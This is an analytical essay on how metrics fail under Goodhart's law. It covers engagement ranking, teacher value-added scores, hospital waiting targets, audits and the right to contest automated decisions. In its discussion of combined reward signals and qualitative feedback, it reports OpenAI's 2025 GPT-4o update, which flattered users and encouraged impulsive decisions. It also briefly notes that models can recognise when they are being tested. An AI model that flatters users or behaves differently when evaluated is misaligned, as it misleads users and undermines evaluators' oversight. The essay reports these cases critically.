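Recommendations may also affect viewers slowly, by changing what creators make. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) combined a year of American viewing histories with surveys at the start and end. Support for illegal or violent political action grew most among 52 participants, who watched videos with 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more grievance language than those watched by 286 participants whose views stayed about the same. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. For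 anger, though, the influence ran both ways in the group that became more extreme, as one would expect if creators were learning what holds an audience. The study is small and correlational, and that group's exposure to anger fell by 31 percent over the year. Still, an experiment that changes only the recommendations on one afternoon could not detect this kind of effect.

Another possibility is that YouTube's recommendations are lopsided from the start. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) used bots with no viewing history to run over 12,000 sessions in YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. YouTube recommended videos by far-left figures 444,116 times and by far-right figures 150,927 times, compared with 1,415 times for the center, moderate left and moderate right combined. The imbalance was present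 from the first step and grew only slightly. This does not contradict the other bot experiments, which compared recommendations with what particular people chose. But Figeac and colleagues cannot tell how much of the imbalance comes from the ranking and how much from what each camp posts. Their far-left category includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who was already famous and was running for president.

### Engagement and what people say they want

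A site could use a poor proxy for satisfaction even if it radicalized nobody. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by asking Twitter users whether they wanted what the ranking gave them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

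The algorithm's choices expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings typically vary), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own trials, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. For political content, then, the metric rose while the value to users that it was supposed to represent fell. This is better evidence for Thomas and Uminsky's point about proxies than anything in their YouTube case.

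The failure is also limited, since across all tweets users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement seems to be a weak but usable guide to what people want in general, and a bad one in politics.

Ranking tweets by what people say they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's roughly twenty tweets this way, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents, so a real platform, with more tweets to choose from, could do better.

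### Test scores and the Washington dismissal

Thomas and Uminsky write of teachers "described as 'creative and motivating' being fired by an algorithm", citing a 2012 Washington Post article by Bill Turque about Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington. Observers rated her lessons as excellent, and colleagues and parents praised her, but Education Week (2012) reported that a low value-added score outweighed these ratings and praise, and the district fired her. Such a score estimates how much a teacher raises pupils' test results, after allowing for differences between classes such as the pupils' earlier scores.

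The "algorithm" that combined her ratings was a weighted average. In Education Next (2022), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff describe the district's system, called IMPACT. Value-added counted for 50 percent of the total and classroom observations for 35 percent, but only for reading and math teachers in grades 4 to 8, who made up fewer than one in five of the district's teachers. Under these weights, a low value-added score can offset excellent observations. A teacher who scores 4 out of 4 from observers, 3 on everything else and 1 on value-added gets a total of 2.35, compared with 3.1 if her value-added score were 2.5.

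Test cheating, which Thomas and Uminsky describe in Georgia, Texas and several other states, could give a good teacher that bad number. Suppose a child is at 50 points, but staff at her previous school altered her answers, so her record shows 60. An honest teacher brings her up to 56, a gain of 6, but the record shows a loss of 4. More than half of Wysocki's pupils had come from another elementary school, and Education Week noted that some Washington teachers risked receiving children with falsely high scores. This explanation is plausible but unproven in Wysocki's case. Still, the example shows how gaming by one person can ruin the measurement of another who did nothing wrong.

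Washington's scores also had simpler faults. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported calculation errors affecting 10 percent of the 440 teachers with value-added scores in 2012–13. The errors made 22 teachers' ratings too low and 22 too high, and led the district to fire one teacher. VAMboozled!, a blog critical of such scores, ran the headline *Fired "Ineffective" Teacher Wins Battle with DC Public Schools*.

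The strongest evidence for test-based scores comes from pupils' later lives. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. Pupils assigned to teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college, earned more, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or about $10,000 per child in a class of 25. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), estimated that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better raised earnings at age 28 by about 1 percent.

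Other researchers disputed these estimates. *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, the project page of Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021), links to replies to critiques by Rothstein and Adler. A central worry with any such estimate is that some teachers get pupils who would have done better anyway. If the results hold, though, test scores are a much better proxy than the Wysocki case suggests, because they capture something that matters decades later.

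Both findings can be true, because a score can be informative about teachers on average and still be badly wrong about an individual teacher. By Goodhart's law, a score that predicts earnings in past records may predict them less well once teachers' jobs depend on it. To defend a system like IMPACT, its supporters need evidence that the score still predicts earnings under those conditions, which past records alone cannot provide.

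### Hospital waits and essay scores

The English hospital case comes from a 2006 study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood. In the 2000s the government set targets for emergency department waiting times and put heavy pressure on hospitals to meet them. According to Thomas and Uminsky, some hospitals canceled scheduled operations to free up staff for the emergency room. Others made patients wait in lines of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

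These responses affected patients differently. Moving staff into the emergency room can shorten waits there, but it leaves people whose operations the hospital canceled worse off. Keeping patients in ambulances hides part of their wait. Calling a stretcher a bed changes little besides the record. An inspector who checked only whether the reported times were accurate would miss the harm from canceled operations.

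Official figures showed 90 percent of patients seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said this had happened to them. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, for example if patients counted from arrival and hospitals from registration. Even so, a gap of 21 percentage points makes the official figure a poor guide to patients' experience.

The gap between the official 90 percent and the 69 percent reported by patients does not show that the target made things worse, because it doesn't include what patients would have reported before the target. If 55 percent would have reported being seen within four hours, the rise to 69 percent was a real improvement, even though the official number was inflated. If the earlier figure was 75 percent, the target coincided with longer waits and false reassurance. Judging the target requires the same patient survey before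 and after it and a count of deaths and canceled operations, ideally with a comparison to a health service that had no such target.

Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 US states used essay-grading software that scored mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated nonsense full of sophisticated words scored well. A separate 2018 study by Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson found that the software gave essays by students from mainland China higher scores than expert human graders did.

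The nonsense essays show that the score can rise without any good writing, but hardly any real students hand in random text. The second finding is more worrying because it involves real students, though its cause is less certain. Memorized passages, which Thomas and Uminsky mention as a possibility, would explain the higher scores. So would any other difference in how software and people weigh long essays and unusual words. The comparison also assumes that the human graders were right.

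Both findings are about programs that measure surface features of a text. A grader built on a modern language model can also assess an essay's content, so random long words should fool it less. It may have other weaknesses, so a school considering one would need to test it on essays written to exploit them as well as on ordinary homework.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Thomas and Uminsky looked for cases where metrics had gone wrong, which is a reasonable way to learn how they fail. Wysocki's firing shows how inflated scores could harm an honest teacher, and the hospital cases show several ways to meet a target without helping patients. An engineer can look for the same weaknesses in a new system.

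But such cases cannot show how often metrics do more harm than good. A careful search would turn up four vivid examples whether 20 or 800 out of 1,000 metrics had failed badly. The examples within the cases were also selected. Chaslot singled out the Russia Today video because it was the most extreme of 84,695, and Wysocki was one of about 4,000 teachers in her district. The later research does not solve this problem, since researchers also tend to study metrics that are already controversial.

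To estimate how often metrics fail, researchers would have to start from a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every target a health service introduced in a given year. They would then measure the goal separately from the metric, and compare the outcome with that of whatever the organization would have used instead. Kate Walsh, then president of the National Council on Teacher Quality, raised this last comparison in a letter about the Wysocki article, reprinted by the blog Learning Boosters (2012). She pointed out that Wysocki's principal could have asked for a waiver, and that one compelling story did not discredit the system. She added that the older evaluations had given teachers the benefit of the doubt for years, "if not an outright free pass", at the expense of their students.

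## The proposed remedies and how well they work

Thomas and Uminsky want to keep using metrics. They write that data can help people test hypotheses and get past hunches, and that numbers are useful in their proper place. Their 2022 article proposes four remedies: using several metrics instead of one, having outsiders audit the system, adding qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, especially those the system will affect most. The 2020 preprint, which does not include the audits, calls its list "evidence based", but most of its evidence is about how metrics fail. It supports the remedies mainly with examples and other people's advice.

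### Several metrics side by side

A slate of metrics is a set of measures that people read together without merging them into one score. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of a technology company that reports how many people it hires from underrepresented groups. That figure can look good even if the company drives those people away within a year, so Thomas and Uminsky would also ask about promotion, retention, share ownership and how many harassment victims have signed confidentiality agreements.

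Their example from practice is the law firm Clifford Chance, which once based bonuses on the hours its lawyers billed to clients. A lawyer can bill more hours by working slowly. The firm replaced billable hours with seven criteria: quality of work, client service, respect for colleagues and mentoring, integrity, support for diversity, contribution to the firm, and contribution to the wider community. Slow work should now show up as poor client service. Thomas and Uminsky took the case from a 2009 article by Andrew Likierman, who argued that gaming several measures at once is much harder than gaming one. They do not report whether the lawyers behaved better afterwards. The criteria are also less like metrics than they appear, because integrity, for example, cannot be counted and a partner has to judge it.

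An invented help desk shows what a slate can reveal. In January the company starts paying its staff a bonus for closing calls quickly. By June its figures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, have changed like this:

| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 | 95 |
| Problems solved on the first call | 80 | 50 |
| Customer rating | 70 | 65 |
| Merged score (weights 50%, 30%, 20%) | 68 | 75.5 |

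Anyone reading the first three rows would suspect that staff are hurrying callers off the phone, but the merged score hides this and rises by 7.5 points. If the company bases bonuses on the merged score, staff benefit from losing 10 points on solved problems whenever that gains them more than 6 points on speed. New weights would only change how many points of speed make up for that loss. With equal weights, the score would be 70 in both months and would still hide the drop in solved problems.

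Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, separates the decision to use several measures from the decision to merge them into one. Merging makes comparison easier and can settle a dispute over which measure to use, but it can also hide what is happening to particular groups. Manheim adds that more measures help little if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. Testing more subjects gains a school nothing if teachers alter the answer sheets. But adding even a crude measure of time spent on art makes a school less likely to drop art altogether.

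However, it is hard to avoid merging metrics. Seven criteria still have to be combined into one bonus, and training a model usually means improving one number. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how combining signals went wrong in ChatGPT. OpenAI scores the model's practice answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was sensible in itself, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

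This is a company's early assessment of one incident. It shows that adding a reasonable measure to a weighted mix can make the result worse, because the other measures then count for less, but it cannot show how often combined signals fail.

A good way to avoid this is to leave some measures out of the sum. The help desk could pay a speed bonus only if staff solve at least 75 percent of problems on the first call, a requirement the June team would fail. A developer could keep a test for flattery out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a model. Manheim also recommends limits, but warns that they can become targets themselves. After regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A slate of measures also covers only what someone thought to measure. OpenAI's release checks, for example, did not include a flattery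 test.

### Outside audits

An external audit might find what the slate of metrics leaves out, because auditors with no stake in a metric can measure the goal in another way. The survey of English emergency patients did this, and its results contradicted the official waiting times.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they lacked, 65 percent could not get the audited organization to commit to fixing problems by a set time, and 53 percent could not require changes before a system went into use. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the organization did not make. An auditor with just one rejected recommendation counted toward that figure, so companies may still follow most of the advice they get.

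Companies also have reasons to avoid audits. Interviewees said that lawyers discouraged them because a company that finds discrimination in its own system can no longer claim ignorance. Independent auditors also get less access. Half of the auditors with no ties to the company said they lacked data or technical access they needed, while none of the internal auditors did. Internal reviews can work. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women. But the public rarely learns what internal auditors find, and the same can be true when a company hires outside auditors. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, put its audit report behind a confidentiality agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

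In 2022, 95 percent of the people surveyed wanted the law to require audits, and European law has since begun to require some. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year and justify in writing any recommendation they reject. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission itself evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers. These rules address the lack of commitment that auditors complained about. They do less to make audits independent, since a platform still chooses and pays its own auditor.

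Audits can also become targets. Over three-quarters of the auditors surveyed checked accuracy and the quality of training data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. A company can do well on the first two and neglect the rest. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, a 2022 case study, raises Goodhart's law as a problem for the metrics that auditors use. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* warns that a completed audit can create a false sense that the problem is solved. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* reports direct evidence that leading models can recognize when someone is testing them, a difficulty that accountants don't have.

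Auditors can respond by changing their tests and comparing the results with harms that people report after release. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues studied outside oversight in other fields and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone accountable. Someone also needs the power to act on them.

### What people notice and what they misjudge

Thomas and Uminsky take their case for qualitative accounts from Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist of The New York Times. Nobody can foresee everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture it. Developers therefore need users to describe their experiences in words.

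The GPT-4o update is a good test of this advice. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the model on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to it. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the rollout finished. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that qualitative concerns would be enough to block a future release, even when the numbers look good.

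The staff had not identified flattery as the problem, however, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also does not say how often the staff had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, a vague objection is a weak reason to cancel one. It would still justify a short delay to find out what felt wrong and write a test for it.

Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers estimated that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, as restated in METR (2026).

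Thomas cited this trial in her January essay *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means having AI write large amounts of code, often with no intention of reading it. Thomas compares it to slot machines that play celebratory sounds when a player bets 20 cents and gets 15 back. Producing more code can likewise feel like progress when much of it is too complex to maintain. She links this to her argument about metrics and concludes that "individuals are terrible judges of their own productivity".

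She reports the trial accurately but draws a broad conclusion from 16 people using the tools of early 2025. Four weeks later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explained why METR could not simply repeat the trial. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people reliably when they ran several AI agents at once. In the new data, programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

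Thomas also treats personal accounts unevenly in the essay. She distrusts programmers who say AI has made them productive, but relies on the programmer Armin Ronacher's account of building many tools he hardly used. She also trusts her own impression that a favorite blogger's posts got worse once AI wrote them. The difference is partly defensible, because Ronacher only had to remember whether he used the tools, which is easier than estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

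Later evidence supports part of her warning. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' output of finished software did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay came from checking the code, as reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. So the amount of code is a poor proxy for useful software, as Thomas suspected, but her evidence that AI slows programmers down is out of date.

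The two cases also suggest that people are better at noticing odd behavior in a model, as OpenAI's testers did, than at estimating a length of time, as METR's programmers had to. METR (2026) still surveys programmers. It calls surveys flawed, because people struggle with complicated questions about quantities, but a useful complement to other evidence. A worrying qualitative account is most useful for deciding what to measure next.

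### Consultation without power

Thomas and Uminsky's fourth remedy is to have the people a metric will affect help develop it. They recommend the Markkula toolkit's exercise on whose interests a team has overlooked, and Diverse Voices, a method from the University of Washington. Diverse Voices organizers pick a draft document on technology policy, identify whose views are missing, and bring together small panels of people with the relevant experience. Past panels have included people who had been in prison, people who do not drive and people on extremely low incomes. The panels comment on the draft, and its authors decide what to change.

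The main objection to that last step is that the panels can give advice but cannot require anyone to follow it. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 41 percent of auditors said it was critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two of the 46 could link to documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the gap. An internal auditor at a social media company said such sessions produced "lots of sticky notes" and perhaps a few small product changes, but had never seen them affect a model or its data.

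Consultation can still help when designers don't know something. Emergency patients could have told officials that waiting times should include time spent waiting in the ambulance. It helps much less when the organization already knows and has other priorities. *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of Myanmar, where people warned Facebook from 2013 onward that others were using the site to incite violence against an ethnic minority. At the start of 2015 the company had two contractors who spoke Burmese. In Germany, where it faced a fine, it quickly hired more than a thousand moderators. A lack of information does not explain the contrast, though the two countries differ in many ways, including how much money Facebook makes in each.

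### Manheim's alternative

Manheim, who cites Thomas and Uminsky, treats this as an engineering problem. Designers should first agree on the goal, because no metric can serve a committee whose members want incompatible things. They should then identify who will be affected, list possible measures, imagine how people would game each one, and set a date to review the choice.

Manheim's proposals overlap with the four remedies but include options that Thomas and Uminsky do not propose. An organization can keep its metric secret, vary the weights at random, or choose among measures after the work is done, so that nobody knows what to game. It can reward people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest score. It can also use a measure only for feedback, such as to pair struggling employees with mentors, or it can stop measuring.

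Manheim's list is more practical than a general call for a fuller picture, and he acknowledges that secret metrics leak with repeated use and that random ones seem unfair. He illustrates the options with examples but does not compare how well they work. Secrecy also conflicts with what Thomas came to emphasize. A fired teacher who wants to challenge her score needs to know how the district calculated it, but a secret formula protects the metric from gaming by hiding that calculation.

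### When the system gets a person wrong

In the 2023 essay, Thomas concentrates on people affected by a wrong decision. They need recourse, a workable way to get the decision corrected. She also argues for contestability, which means designing a system from the start so that people can question its results. She says appeals should be meaningful and timely, a standard she takes from a set of principles for content moderation.

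Her main case is from Arkansas, where the state introduced an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people received. An error in the code cut care for people with cerebral palsy. One of them, Tammy Dobbs, needed help to get out of bed and have breakfast. When she asked why she had lost hours, officials told her only that the algorithm had decided. Thomas (2025), in *AI & medicine*, stresses that the patients noticed the mistake first but could not get anyone to act on it. It took a long court case to reveal the error and restore their care. The algorithm's creator, who earned royalties from it, told a journalist that explaining decisions was not the company's job and blamed policymakers.

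The Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks, even while on benefits. The system could demand money from a person who had reported everything correctly. To disprove the debt, people needed documents that most of them no longer had. The government went from issuing 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week. Robodebt turned out to be unlawful, and it drove some of its victims to suicide.

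Better metrics might have exposed both failures sooner. If Arkansas had tracked cuts in care by diagnosis, the sudden drop for people with cerebral palsy would have stood out. But a metric describes a system as a whole, and Dobbs needed someone to restore her own care. Even if Robodebt had been 99 percent accurate, at 20,000 debts a week it would have issued 200 false ones a week, or 10,400 a year, more than half the total number of debts the government used to issue in a year. Each person who received a false debt would have needed an appeal.

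Metrics also depend on whether people can contest decisions. An agency might judge its system by the share of debts it cancels after an appeal. If appealing is almost impossible, that share will be close to zero and the system will look excellent.

Even an appeal is not enough if the person hearing it has no authority. Thomas describes a Frenchwoman whose case manager agreed that a software error had stopped her benefits but had no power to restore them. Proper appeals need staff who can overrule the computer. Those staff cost money, and governments often automate to save money. If hiring them would use up the savings, much of the saving came from leaving claimants to bear the cost of the errors.

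Thomas's students often point out that people make mistakes and hide behind rules too. She replies that automation lets an institution repeat the same mistake cheaply on a huge scale, and gives everyone involved something else to blame. She calls this concentrating power, and it can happen even when a system works perfectly. Police in several American cities have used facial recognition to identify people protesting against police racism, and a lower error rate would make that easier.

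Individual recourse misses some harm that is spread thinly over many people. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) reports that after the United States began using the face-recognition service ID.me for unemployment benefits, the number of recipients fell by 40 percent in three weeks. Nobody knows how many of the lost recipients were fraudsters and how many gave up. People who give up do not appeal, and neither do people whose only harm is that they trust public services a little less. Thomas and Bartolo compare this to air pollution, where a resident may never be able to prove which factory caused her asthma. European environmental law allows people to show harm to society as a whole, and Thomas and Bartolo suggest that laws on algorithms also need to address such harm.
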